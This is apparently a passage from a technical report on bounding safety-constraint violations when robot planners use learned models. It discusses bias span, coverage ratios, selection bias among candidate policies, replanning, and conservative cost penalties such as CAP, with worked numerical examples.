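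Minorization limits the bias span to 1/α. Suppose two copies of the system start in different states, and at each step a shared coin flip determines, with probability α, that their next states won't depend on their current ones. The first time this happens, both copies can move to the same state, and from then on they incur the same costs. This takes 1/α steps on average, and the costs differ by at most 1 at each step before it, so the expected total difference is at most 1/α. The first robot in this report satisfies the condition with α = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, which gives a bound of 1/0.20 = 5, equal to its bias span.

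The same quantity governs how errors build up over time. Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, survey simulation methods that replace each exact step of a Markov chain with a cheaper approximate one. In total variation, their basic theorem limits the distance between the exact and approximate distributions after n steps to

δ × min(n, 1/α),

if both chains start in the same way. The bound grows linearly at first, as in the earlier section on horizons, and then stops growing after about 1/α steps. Either chain may be the one that satisfies the condition. For the robot with failing steering, α is 0.001, since a working robot fails with that probability and a failed one stays failed. The bound therefore stops growing only when it reaches 1. Rudolf and colleagues add that arguments of this type have difficulty accounting for errors that cancel, and can give poor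 estimates for systems that mix slowly.

On a large floor, α is usually zero for a single step, for the same reason that the one-step ergodicity coefficient is 1. If the condition holds for blocks of N steps instead, the bias span is at most N/α.

### Resets

Designers can guarantee minorization by resetting the robot to its starting state with probability r at each step. Then α is at least r, and the bias span is at most 1/r. If episodes average 1,000 steps, r is 0.001 and the span is at most 1,000. To guarantee the rate to within one percentage point, δ must then be at most 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001.

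Lobel and Parr's sharper bound hardly changes this requirement, giving 0.0099 instead of 0.01 for these numbers. The bound applies because the average cost with random resets equals the discounted cost rate from the starting state with γ = 1 − r.

The reset has to undo the failure. Carrying a robot with broken steering back to its starting position doesn't help if the steering stays broken. If each reset includes a repair, the failure becomes temporary, but how often resets happen still matters. With a failure probability of 0.001 per step, the robot spends about half its time in a zone if resets happen every 1,000 steps on average, and 0.9% if they happen every 10.

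### Contraction

Some systems recover even though the effect of their starting state never disappears completely. In the channel whose sides push a robot back towards the middle, two robots that start in different places drift together but may never occupy the same spot. The relevant property is contraction in Wasserstein distance. It holds when the distance between two next-state distributions is at most L times the distance between the two starting states, with L below 1.

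Suppose the cost changes by at most L_c per unit of distance. Two copies that start a distance D apart are on average at most L^t·D apart after t steps, so their expected costs at that step differ by at most L_c·L^t·D. Adding this up over all steps gives L_c·D/(1 − L). The bias function therefore changes by at most L_c/(1 − L) per unit of distance, and

|g − ĝ| ≤ L_c·W/(1 − L),

where W is the one-step Wasserstein error. If L = 0.9, W = 1 cm and the cost changes by at most 1 per metre, the rate error is at most 0.10. If L = 0.99, the bound is 1.

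Minorization and contraction suit different systems. A robot with a fixed probability of returning to its dock from anywhere on the floor satisfies minorization, even if small differences in position grow rapidly between returns. Contraction is more useful in the channel.

### Two routes to a bound for planners

In *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, Zhou, Song and Yüksel use both conditions to analyse planners that minimise average cost in a learned model. Let h* be the bias function of the best policy in the true system, and let D be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the expected value of h* at the next state. The results below assume that the cost function is known exactly.

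| | With minorization | With the vanishing discount |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the lowest average costs in the two systems | At most D | At most K·W |
| Extra true cost of using the model's best policy | At most (1 + 2/α)·D + (2 + α)·D_ρ | At most 2K·W |

The minorization column requires both systems to satisfy the condition with the same α, but their ρ may differ. D_ρ is the difference between the expected values of h* under the two systems' fixed distributions. In the other column, W is the largest one-step Wasserstein error, and K limits how steeply the optimal discounted values change from state to state.

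The vanishing-discount approach takes a bound for discounted costs, multiplies it by 1 − γ and lets γ tend to 1. A bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² would still go to infinity, so the paper first derives one proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The same slope limit K must also hold for all γ close to 1. If the true system and the model both contract (L < 1), their values of L_c/(1 − L) give such a limit. The approach also requires a compact state space, which in practice means a bounded one that includes its boundary.

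The factor of 1 + 2/α in the minorization column makes the bound much looser. It is 11 for α = 0.2 and 2,001 for α = 0.001, and this is in addition to the effect that slow recovery already has on h*, and therefore on D. The advantage is that, apart from D_ρ, the bound measures the model's error only through the true system's bias function, which doesn't change when the designers retrain the model.

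These theorems don't directly cover a planner that maximises reward under a cost limit d, which needs to know how far the true cost of its own policy exceeds the predicted cost. The proof of the minorization result bounds this difference by 2D/α + (2 + α)·D_ρ for the cost-minimising policy. For any single policy whose model has one regime, the Poisson identity gives the simpler bound, which has no separate factor of 1/α.

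### Every policy the planner might choose

A planner selects its policy after the designers have made their assumptions, so those assumptions have to hold for every candidate, not just a few tested ones. For example, a floor might have two rooms, A and B, joined by a door. One policy leaves A and stays in B, and another leaves B and stays in A, so each has a single long-run regime. But a planner can combine them into a third policy that stays in whichever room it starts in. This policy has two regimes, and if only B contains hazard zones, its long-run violation rate depends on where it starts.

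To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues state that their vanishing-discount result holds if the true system is positive Harris recurrent under every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. This means, roughly, that from any start the system is certain to keep returning to every region where it spends a positive share of its time in the long run. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, likewise assumes that every state is reachable from every other under every such policy. The paper then shows that the loss from small model errors is proportional to their size. Each policy has its own constant, and the constant in this result is twice the largest of them. The paper doesn't compute it, and a single policy that recovers very slowly can make it very large. With 20 states and two actions, there are about a million policies.

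Montes-de-Oca and Salem-Silva (2005), in *Estimates for Perturbations of Average Markov Decision Processes with a Minimal State*, show that recovery under one policy can guarantee recovery under all the others. Consider a warehouse robot whose state is its backlog of orders. Suppose that, given the same orders, the slowest policy always leaves a backlog at least as large as any other policy would. If the slowest policy keeps emptying the backlog quickly enough, so does every other policy. When this holds in both the true system and the model, their theorem bounds the loss from using the model's best policy. For costs between 0 and 1, the bound shrinks almost as fast as δ·log(1/δ). The robot with failing steering has no comparable worst policy, because once broken it never returns to its working state.

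### Violation costs that jump

The contraction bound needs a finite L_c, which a violation cost doesn't have because it jumps at the edge of a zone. Zhou and colleagues also require a continuous cost for their minorization results, so those results don't cover a violation cost either.

Contraction can't make up for this. For example, a controller moves a robot a tenth of the remaining distance to a resting point at every step, so L = 0.9. The true resting point is 6.001, the model's is 5.999, and the hazard is everything beyond 6. The one-step error is 0.0002, and the predicted and true positions are never more than 0.002 apart if they start together. But the predicted position settles outside the hazard and the true position settles inside it, so the predicted cost rate is 0 when the true rate is 1.

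Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, relate this to how a sequence of models converges to the true system. Under weak convergence, the models' expected values approach the true ones for continuous bounded functions. Under setwise convergence and convergence in total variation, they do so for all bounded functions that have a well-defined expectation, including a violation cost that is either 0 or 1. Deterministic models whose predictions approach those of a deterministic system converge only weakly.

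Noise can repair the problem. If the next position is a predicted mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then moving the mean by m changes the probability of a violation by at most m/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4m/σ. The cost still jumps, but the expected cost at the next step changes gradually. When both systems have this noise and the model's mean contracts with factor L, the contraction argument gives

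|g − ĝ| ≤ 0.4 × (mean error in the predicted mean)/(σ(1 − L)),

where the mean is over the states that the policy really visits. If σ is ten times smaller, the bound is ten times larger, and without noise there is no bound.

The designers can also replace the violation cost with a graded one. Suppose the hazard begins at a distance of 6 from the centre. A cost that rises linearly from 0 at distance 5 to 1 at distance 6, and stays at 1 beyond that, is never lower than the violation cost. Its long-run average is therefore an upper bound on the violation rate, and L_c is 1. The graded cost is another form of the earlier buffer around the zones. It uses up part of the limit because the robot now incurs cost on safe floor between distances 5 and 6.

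### A linear system

The following example has noise, contraction and a single regime, and its one-step error is small by the usual measures. Let x be a robot's sideways distance from the centre of a corridor, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step

x′ = θx + standard normal noise,

and a violation occurs when |x| exceeds 6. In reality θ is 0.95, so the controller removes 5% of the displacement per step. The model has θ = 0.90. This is an easy mistake to make from little data: with a log of 100 steps, the standard error of the usual estimate of θ is about 0.03.

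The stationary distribution of such a system is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(1 − θ²):

| | True system | Model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Long-run variance of x | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.20 | 2.29 |
| Share of steps with \|x\| > 6 | 6.1% | 0.9% |

From position x, the predicted mean is off by 0.05|x|, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is (0.05x)²/2. Averaged over the true long-run positions, this is only about 0.013 nats per step, and the mean δ is about 0.05. The true rate is still almost seven times the predicted one, because at every step the model errs in the same direction, pulling the robot too strongly towards the centre. This nearly halves the predicted long-run variance, and the hazard is in the tails, where a change in variance has the greatest effect.

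The designers could notice the discrepancy by comparing the spread of positions in a long log with the spread in the model, but the comparison is valid only if the log comes from the policy they intend to use. Some models are also built to preserve a known stationary distribution.

The standard conditions for a bound differ in how useful they are here. The bias span is infinite, because a robot that starts far enough away takes arbitrarily long to return. The return time grows slowly with distance, though. In the model, the robot's mean position takes about 5 steps to fall below 6 from 10, and about 49 steps from 1,000. One-step minorization gives a bound too large to be useful, even if we only consider starting positions up to 10 on either side, because the next-state distributions from the two ends barely overlap and 1/α is about 4 × 10¹⁸. Over blocks of N = 20 steps, the distributions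 overlap by 59%, and N/α is about 34.

The prediction error of 0.05|x| has no upper limit either. Rudolf and colleagues use this type of system to show that a bound based on the largest one-step error can fail to apply even when the two systems are close. We can instead divide the error at each state by a weight such as 1 + |x| and show that the system tends to move back whenever the weight is large. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (Rudolf and Schweizer, 2015) derives a bound this way. Its formula limits the Wasserstein distance between the two stationary distributions to about 9.0, while the actual distance is 0.72. Rudolf and Schweizer prove that the bound's dependence on the error in θ can't be improved in general, but their proof uses noise with a non-zero mean.

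A violation cost requires their total variation bound instead, which is much weaker. One of its constants is known only to be at least 1. Even if that constant equals 1, the bound on the distance is about 44, although the distance can't exceed 1 and is actually 0.16.

The formula for Gaussian noise gives a better bound because it averages the error over the positions that the robot visits. The mean error in the predicted position is 0.128, so the bound on the rate error is 0.4 × 0.128/(1 − 0.9) = 0.51, while the actual error is 0.052. The bound is informative, but a designer with a limit of 6% couldn't use it. To guarantee the rate to within one percentage point, the formula requires θ to be accurate to about 0.001, and it takes a log of roughly 100,000 steps to make the standard error that small. An error of 0.004 in θ would actually be small enough.

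The graded cost that starts at distance 5 does not help here. It raises the predicted rate from 0.9% to 1.7%, and its slope of 1 is more than twice the slope the noise already provides.

### Can recurrence be checked from data?

For a small system, designers can estimate the recovery time from one long run. They count transitions, estimate the transition matrix from the counts and compute how quickly its powers converge. For the first robot, the estimates from the log in the opening section give a factor of 1 − 0.01 − 0.19 = 0.80, so the influence of the starting state is multiplied by 0.80 at each step. This happens to equal the true factor, although the predicted violation rate is half the true one.

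In larger systems, the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the data on the state that is hardest to leave. Suppose the robot leaves some state with probability 0.001 per step. The relative error of an estimated exit probability is about one over the square root of the number of exits, so estimating it to within 25% takes about 16 exits, or 16,000 steps in that state. If the robot spends 1% of its time there, the log must cover about 1.6 million steps.

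These calculations assume that the state appears in the log. If the two-state robot also has a 0.001 probability of failing permanently at each step, there is a 37% chance that its first 1,000 steps contain no failure. A log without a failure has the same distribution as the log of a robot that can't fail, so no statistical procedure can tell the two apart. The estimated mixing time would be about 6 steps, but the true system takes hundreds of steps to approach its only long-run regime, in which every step is a violation. The problem is worse if the designers discard runs that ended in a breakdown, because every remaining run then looks reliable.

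If a log of n steps contains no failures, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 3/n per step. To bound the average cost rate, they also need to know how long failures last. If failures last T steps on average, the log must contain about 300T failure-free steps to show that their contribution is below 1%. If repairs take 1,000 steps, the log needs about 300,000. But a log without failures gives no information about T, and if a failure is permanent, no finite log is long enough.

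Results on learning from a single run therefore assume recurrence rather than prove it. Zhou and colleagues divide a continuous state space into cells, estimate the transition probabilities between cells from one run, and bound the average-cost loss of the resulting policy. They assume that the system spends a positive fraction of its time in every cell in the long run, and that time averages converge at a known exponential rate. A permanent failure violates the first assumption, because the long-run fraction of time spent in the working robot's cells is then zero.

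Even when the assumptions hold, the bound needs a lot of data if some transitions are rare. To carry minorization over from the true system to the estimated model, the proof requires every estimated transition probability to be at least half the true one. The bound includes a term for the chance that this fails, which shrinks only once the number of steps is large compared with 1/(κ²λ²), where κ is the long-run share of the rarest combination of cell and action, and λ is the smallest non-zero transition probability between cells. If κ is 0.01 and λ is 0.001, 1/(κ²λ²) is ten billion steps.

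Designers therefore need evidence about recovery from outside the log, such as the physics of the machine, reliability tests of its parts or a repair schedule. A repair schedule is the easiest of these to rely on. If a technician inspects the robot with probability 0.1 at each step and can fix any fault, the bias span is at most 10, whether or not the log contains a failure.

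## When the planner chooses the policy

A repair schedule can limit the bias span of every policy a robot might follow. But the bias-span bound also contains the mean one-step error over the states and actions that the policy visits, and designers measure that error on a log from another policy. When a planner searches the model for a policy, that policy may lead the robot to states that the log hardly covers. The search also favours policies whose costs the model understates. If the planner replans at every step, the robot's long-run behaviour can differ from all of those plans.

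### The coverage ratio

Let ν(s,a) be the share of the log in which the robot is in state s and takes action a. Let μ(s,a) be the long-run share of the same pair when the robot follows the planned policy in the true environment. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of μ(s,a)/ν(s,a) over all states and actions. Since μ(s,a) is at most C·ν(s,a) everywhere,

mean δ under the planned policy = Σ μ(s,a)δ(s,a) ≤ C · Σ ν(s,a)δ(s,a) = C × mean δ on the log.

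The bias-span bound therefore becomes

g ≤ ĝ + span(ĥ) × C × mean δ on the log.

If the mean δ on the log is 0.001 and C is 50, the mean δ under the planned policy can be as high as 0.05. With a bias span of 5, the true rate could then exceed the predicted rate by as much as 0.25. For the policy that produced the log, C is 1, so the true rate could exceed the predicted rate by at most 0.005.

This worst case can happen. Suppose the log spends 0.1% of its steps in a side corridor where the model is completely wrong, and the model is exact everywhere else. A policy that spends 5% of its time in the corridor has a mean δ of 0.05. If the log never enters the corridor, the model looks perfect on held-out data, but C is infinite.

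Designers can't compute C, because μ depends on the true dynamics, but they can compute the long-run shares that the model predicts. The identity with the true bias function h uses these shares and gives the same bound, except that C is now the largest ratio of the model's shares to the log's shares, and span(h) replaces span(ĥ). The designers then need an upper limit on span(h). If a repair schedule limits it to 10 and the ratio is 3, then with a mean δ of 0.001 on the log, the rate error is at most 0.03.

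A uniform bound on δ makes the coverage ratio unnecessary. If δ is at most 0.001 for every state and action, its mean is at most 0.001 under any policy. But an average over a log gives only a weak uniform bound. With 100 states, two actions and a log spread evenly over the 200 pairs, a single pair can have a δ of 0.2 when the mean is 0.001. Ross and Bagnell point out that an even spread is often the best choice for data collected in advance, although the guarantee then gets worse as the number of states and actions grows. Collecting evenly spread data also usually requires a way to put the system into any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a robot.

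### Feasibility and optimality

Ross and Bagnell analyse a planner that minimises discounted cost in a model fitted to a fixed log. They compare its policy with any other policy, such as the best one in the true environment. Restated as a cost per step, the planned policy's extra cost is at most

(C + C′) × mean δ on the log × γ/(1 − γ),

where C′ is the coverage ratio of the comparison policy. They construct examples in which the bound is exact.

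They regard C′ as unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where the log has little data. C is the drawback of using a fixed log. It is unknown until the planner chooses a policy, so a guarantee given in advance has to use the largest ratio among all policies the planner could return.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, write such comparisons as an exact sum. For average reward, let R be the true rate and R̂ the predicted one, π the planned policy and π′ the comparison policy. Then

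R(π′) − R(π) = [R̂(π′) − R̂(π)] + [R(π′) − R̂(π′)] + [R̂(π) − R(π)].

If there is no cost limit and π is the best policy in the model, the first bracket is at most zero. The other two brackets are the model's errors for two different policies.

To show that a policy π is feasible, meaning that it keeps within the cost limit, we need only an upper bound on one error, g(π) − ĝ(π). If the model predicts that π meets the limit and overstates its cost, π still meets the limit. A log of cautious driving may therefore be enough to approve a cautious policy, even if it contains no evidence about the reward a bolder policy would earn.

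Optimality is harder to guarantee with a cost limit than without one. Suppose the best permitted policy has a true cost rate of 0.058, the limit is 0.06, and the model overstates the rate by 0.005. The planner rejects this policy because its predicted rate is 0.063. The first bracket can then be positive, since the planner chose the best of the remaining policies. The chosen policy may be safe but earn much less than the rejected one.

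### New data from each planned policy

Ross and Bagnell remove C from their bound by collecting data from the planned policies. They adapt DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for learning to imitate an expert. In each round, the planner finds a policy in the current model and the robot runs it. Half of the round's data comes from this policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations. The designers then refit the model to all the data so far.

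Since the planned policy supplies half of the round's data, its coverage ratio relative to that data is at most 2. Suppose each model has a mean δ of 0.001 on the data from the round that runs its planned policy, measured before refitting the model to that data. The mean δ under the planned policies is then at most 0.002. If the policies' bias spans in the model are at most 5, their true cost rates exceed their predicted rates by at most 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the fixed log with C = 50.

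In practice the theorem bounds only an average over rounds, because it relies on a no-regret learning algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. An average may not be enough to enforce a cost limit. If nine policies out of ten have a true rate of 0.05 and the tenth has a rate of 0.15, the average meets a limit of 0.06, but the tenth policy exceeds it. The final policy has a guarantee of its own only if the policies converge over the rounds. The robot also incurs the violations of every policy it tries along the way.

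If the method doesn't find a good policy, the designers learn that no model in the class predicts the combined data well and that they need a richer class. With a fixed log, however, a model can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell compared the fixed-log method with DAgger on a simulated helicopter, using three exploration distributions. For hovering, the fixed-log method worked well with only one of the three, while DAgger worked with all of them. An earlier method used expert data only in the first round, and its performance levelled off, which they attribute to a lack of exploration in later rounds. The tests measured total cost but imposed no limit on it.

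The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a nearly optimal policy in each model. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that DAgger may perform poorly when the planner doesn't do this, and most planners don't in complex problems. Feasibility doesn't depend on the assumption, because designers can compute ĝ for whatever policy the planner returns.

### Staying close to the old policy

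Another way to limit the effect of changing states is to limit the change in the policy. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that produced the log. The condition-number bound for Markov chains then says that the long-run shares of states differ by at most κε, where κ is the condition number of the old policy in the true environment. The different actions add at most another ε. Since δ never exceeds 1,

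mean δ under the new policy ≤ mean δ on the log + (κ + 1)ε.

With κ = 5 and ε = 0.01, the mean δ can rise from 0.001 to 0.061. That is slightly worse than the result for a coverage ratio of 50, even though the new policy changes at most 1% of the action probability in any state. But this bound stays finite when the new policy visits states missing from the log, where it must allow for the model being completely wrong.

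In *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to discounted reward. (This Luo and Xu are not the pair who wrote the survey.) They thought a useful bound for all models and policies would be difficult, if not impossible, to construct, so they derived one for policies near a reference policy. This bound adds the model's error on the states the reference policy visits to a penalty for moving away from that policy. In each round, their algorithm chooses a policy and a model together to maximise the predicted reward minus the bound.

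If the true dynamics are among the candidate models and the optimiser succeeds in every round, the true reward never falls, because the old policy paired with the true dynamics is always one of the options. The error bound for this pair is zero, so its score equals the old policy's true reward. The chosen pair scores at least as much, and the new policy's true reward is at least that pair's score.

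This guarantee doesn't limit costs, since reward can rise while violations become more frequent. To limit costs, a designer would need a second bound of the same kind for the cost, and would have to keep the predicted cost plus this bound within d. In their experiments, Luo and Xu's team dropped the requirement to stay near the reference policy because the model was accurate enough without it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version they tested.

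In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO) and proved a similar bound. In terms of cost per step, the true discounted rate exceeds the predicted one by at most

2γ(ε_m + 2ε)/(1 − γ) + 4ε,

where ε_m is the model's error in total variation on the old policy's states. For γ = 0.99, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.0025, even if ε_m is zero.

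They then analysed short rollouts, in which the model starts from a state in the log and runs for k steps. A larger k lets the new policy influence more of the predicted trajectory but also adds model error. In their bound, again in terms of cost per step, each additional step adds at least 4ε and saves at most 2ε, so the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

Janner and colleagues suspected that the bound overstated the model's error on states outside the log, so they measured how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data. If a linear estimate of this growth replaces the worst case in the analysis, the best k is above zero when the error is low enough. This result is useful for design, but it is no longer a guarantee, because the estimate may be wrong for the next policy.

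### Selection favours hidden costs

Even if a model is equally accurate for every candidate policy, choosing among the candidates makes its prediction for the chosen policy too optimistic. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 policies, all with a true violation rate of 2%. The limit is 1%, so none of them is feasible. The errors in their predicted rates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. For a policy to look feasible, its predicted rate must be at least two standard deviations too low, which has a probability of 2.3%. About 23 policies therefore look feasible, and the best-looking one has a predicted rate of about 0.4%.

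| Candidate policies | Expected number that look feasible | Chance that at least one does | Average of the lowest predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 23 | Almost 100% | 0.4% |

The predictions are unbiased across the 1,000 policies, so a designer who checked a random sample of the policies would find no systematic error. The bias appears only among the policies that pass the test.

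A planner can choose an unsafe policy even when many safe ones are available. Suppose 500 of the policies never enter a zone, and the model predicts this correctly, while the other 500 save time by cutting through zones on 2% of their steps. About 11 of the fast policies look feasible. A planner that maximises reward within the limit chooses one of these 11 over all 500 safe policies.

The example assumes that every policy has a true rate of 2% and that the prediction errors are independent. If the true rates also varied around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, some of the low predictions would partly reflect low true rates, and a policy predicted at 1% would have a true rate of 1.5% on average. If all the policies instead had the same true rate but crossed the same mispredicted patch of floor, their errors would be the same. Either all of them would look feasible or none would,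 so the chance of a false approval would stay at 2.3% however many candidates there were.

This effect can appear without the planner listing a thousand policies. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions and can take one of two routes at each. Every route actually adds 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate, so every policy has a rate of 2%. The model predicts each route's contribution with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.04 points. For a policy fixed in advance, the predicted total has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points. But a planner that takes the route with the lower prediction at every junction is in effect searching about a million policies using just 40 estimates, and its predicted total is too low by 0.45 points on average.

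The errors are often larger where data is scarce, which makes the problem worse. Ross and Bagnell observe that a model may greatly underestimate the cost of rarely explored regions, and that the planner may then choose a policy that sends the robot there. Such a policy has both a large coverage ratio and a cost that the model underestimates.

Selection doesn't always have a large effect. Janner and colleagues compared a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The returns were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real ones. They attribute this to short rollouts, which give the policy less chance to exploit the model's errors. Their algorithm also kept adding data from the current policy to the log. They measured returns rather than violations, so the result shows only that a planner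 doesn't always exploit its model's errors.

### Bounds that hold for every policy

A bound that holds for all the candidate policies at once also holds for the one the planner chooses, however it chooses. In the example with 1,000 policies, a designer who wants to be 99% sure about one policy fixed in advance has to allow for an error of 1.2 points. Being 99% sure about all 1,000 at once takes an allowance of 2.1 points, and a million policies take 2.8, so the allowance grows slowly with the number of policies. But the limit is 1%, so even the 1.2-point allowance is too large for any policy to pass with a model this inaccurate.

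With a dynamics model, the designers can bound errors for each transition distribution instead of for each policy. If they know that δ is at most some value for every state and action, the bias-span bound follows for every policy without further statistical argument. With 20 states and two actions, limits on 40 transition distributions cover about a million deterministic policies. The planner can search all of them without weakening the guarantee, and the designers only have to compute span(ĥ) for the policy it returns.

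A limit on the mean δ over the log also still holds after the planner selects a policy, because that choice changes only C and the bias span. Total variation has this advantage because it covers every function of the next state, including every policy's bias function. A limit on the error measured through one policy's bias function doesn't carry over to another policy.

A model with low average error can also make the one mistake that leads the planner to the wrong action. Vemula and colleagues describe a system in which the action at a single state, A, determines whether the system goes to a costly state. They compare a model that is wrong only at A with one that is right only at A. Ordinary training selects the first because it has the lower prediction error, but only the second leads the planner to the right action.

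*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* replaces average accuracy with worst-case accuracy over policies. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize the difference between true and predicted value, and the other adjusts the model to reduce it. If the largest difference between true and predicted cost is small when training ends, the prediction is accurate for whichever policy in the class the planner chooses.

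Finding the worst policy directly is hard, so the paper uses a substitute. It defines a second reinforcement learning problem in the true environment, where the reward at each step is the model's one-step error in that state. The highest value that a policy can achieve in this problem, multiplied by a constant, bounds the prediction error for every policy. For long-run averages, the same idea gives

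g ≤ ĝ + span(ĥ) × δ*,

where δ* is the highest long-run mean of δ that any policy can achieve. This can be much lower than the largest δ. Suppose the model is completely wrong at one spot and exact elsewhere. The largest δ is 1, but if no policy can return to the spot in fewer than 100 steps, δ* is at most 0.01.

In practice, a neural network called a critic estimates the model's errors, and the algorithm collects more data where they are large. In one test, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind pushed it downwards. A random policy collected little data in the gap, and the first model predicted the wind badly. The critic estimated large errors there, so the algorithm collected much more data from the gap in later rounds, and the final model predicted the wind correctly.

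On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions with the most difficult dynamics by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The standard model in this comparison had only the original data, which underrepresented the difficult regions, so much of the gain may come from the new data rather than the new objective.

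In a further experiment, policies trained entirely inside the new method's finished models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks when run in the original environments. Policies trained inside models fitted by maximum likelihood to data from a reward-seeking policy failed on three of the four. Both methods used a million steps in the original environment, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

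A drawback of the method is that its data-collecting policy seeks out model errors in the real environment with no limit on the cost it incurs. If the model is least accurate inside hazard zones, a robot will spend much of its training there.

### Replanning at every step

Many planners never produce a complete policy. At each step, they search for the best sequence of actions over the next H steps, carry out the first action, observe the new state and plan again. If the chosen action depends only on the current state, this procedure is a stationary policy, and the earlier bounds apply to it. If the planner keeps a memory, such as its previous plan, the memory becomes part of the state. The predicted rate ĝ in those bounds is the long-run cost rate of the whole procedure when it runs in the model, not the cost predicted for any single plan.

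A plan's predicted cost rate can differ greatly from the true rate even if the model is perfect. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every step that it works inside a hazard zone and nothing for waiting outside. It can enter and leave within one step, so it faces the same choice every time. The planner looks 10 steps ahead, and the limit of 0.1 allows one violation per plan. If the planner even slightly prefers earlier rewards, the best plan is to work now and wait for the next nine steps. After each step, the planner starts again with a fresh allowance, so the robot works at every step. Every plan has a predicted rate of 0.1, but the robot's true rate is 1. If the planner slightly preferred later rewards, it would always put the work in the last step of the plan, and the robot would never work.

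Plans can also miss violations that occur after their last step. Suppose a robot on a slope needs 15 steps to stop but plans only 10 steps ahead. Every plan is free of violations until the robot is 10 steps from a zone, and by then no plan can avoid entering it.

Designers can find the correct ĝ by running the planner inside the model and replanning at each simulated step. In the first example, this would immediately reveal the rate of 1. However, it takes a lot of computation, because a simulation of 100,000 steps requires 100,000 searches.

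Replanning reduces the trajectory error that accumulates under a fixed plan. Suppose a robot following a straight line drifts 1 cm to the left at every step, and its model doesn't predict the drift. If it carries out a fixed plan of 50 steps, it ends up 50 cm from the line. If it observes its position and replans at every step, it corrects the previous drift and stays within 1 cm of the line. In the bias-span bound, this feedback reduces the bias span because the robot recovers faster, but it doesn't change the one-step error.

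A small trajectory error can still cause a large rate error, because the violation cost jumps at the edge of a zone. If a zone begins half a centimetre to the left of the line, the robot is inside it after every step, but a simulation of the planner in the model predicts no violations.

A condition on each single step can prevent a replanning robot from using its allowance again and again. Before planning begins, the designers choose a function φ of the state. In state s, the planner may choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, only if

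expected cost now + Σ P̂(s′|s)φ(s′) ≤ d + φ(s).

The function φ keeps an account of costs that the robot will incur later. A step that leads to a state with a higher φ uses up part of the allowance immediately. Averaging the condition over the robot's true long-run shares, as in the proofs of the two identities, gives

g ≤ d + μ(P − P̂)φ ≤ d + span(φ) × mean δ.

This holds for any planner that obeys the condition, regardless of its horizon or the policy it produces. Since φ is fixed in advance, the designers can also measure the model's error through φ alone, without considering every bias function that might arise. They still need enough data from the states the robot will visit.

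A convenient choice for φ is the model's bias function for a cautious policy with a predicted rate of at most d. By the Poisson equation, the cautious policy's own actions always satisfy the condition, so the planner always has a permitted action. For the robot that works inside a zone, the situation never changes, so φ is constant and the condition limits the expected cost of each step to 0.1. The robot may then work with probability 0.1 at each step, which gives a true rate of 0.1. If the model is imperfect, the true rate can exceed d by span(φ) times the mean δ, so the planner has to aim for a rate below the limit.

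## Planning with a safety margin

A policy planned to meet the cost limit exactly will exceed it whenever the model understates that policy's cost. To prevent this, designers can add a penalty for possible model error to the predicted cost of each step and require the penalized cost to stay within the limit. If the penalties are large enough, every policy that passes this test also stays within the limit in the true environment. However, penalties large enough to prove this often rule out every policy.

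### Inflated costs

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind, called CAP. It repeatedly fits the model to all the data so far, plans a policy in the model, and runs that policy to collect more data.

CAP limits discounted cost. Let V(s) again be a policy's expected discounted cost from state s in the true environment, and let β be a number that the span of V never exceeds, whatever the policy. Let ν̂(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, according to the model. On a per-step scale, CAP's "cost simulation lemma" then says that

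true rate ≤ predicted rate + γβ Σ ν̂(s,a)δ(s,a).

The earlier simulation lemma used the largest δ, while this one averages δ over the model's shares, which the planner can compute. Ma and colleagues state this lemma for any integral probability metric, so designers could use the Wasserstein distance if V changes gradually from state to state.

The designers don't know δ either, but suppose they have a penalty u(s,a) that is at least δ(s,a) for every state and action. CAP then solves a linear program like the one in the opening section, with discounted shares instead of long-run shares and with the cost constraint

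Σ ν̂(s,a)[c(s,a) + γβu(s,a)] ≤ d.

By the lemma, the left side of the constraint is at least the true cost rate, so every policy that satisfies the constraint also meets the limit in the true environment. A policy that spends much of its time where data is scarce has a high inflated cost, which removes the advantage of exploiting the model's errors there.

### How large the penalty must be

For a system with |S| states and |A| actions, the CAP theorem gives the penalty

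u(s,a) = √( |S|/(8n) · ln(4|S||A|/p) ),

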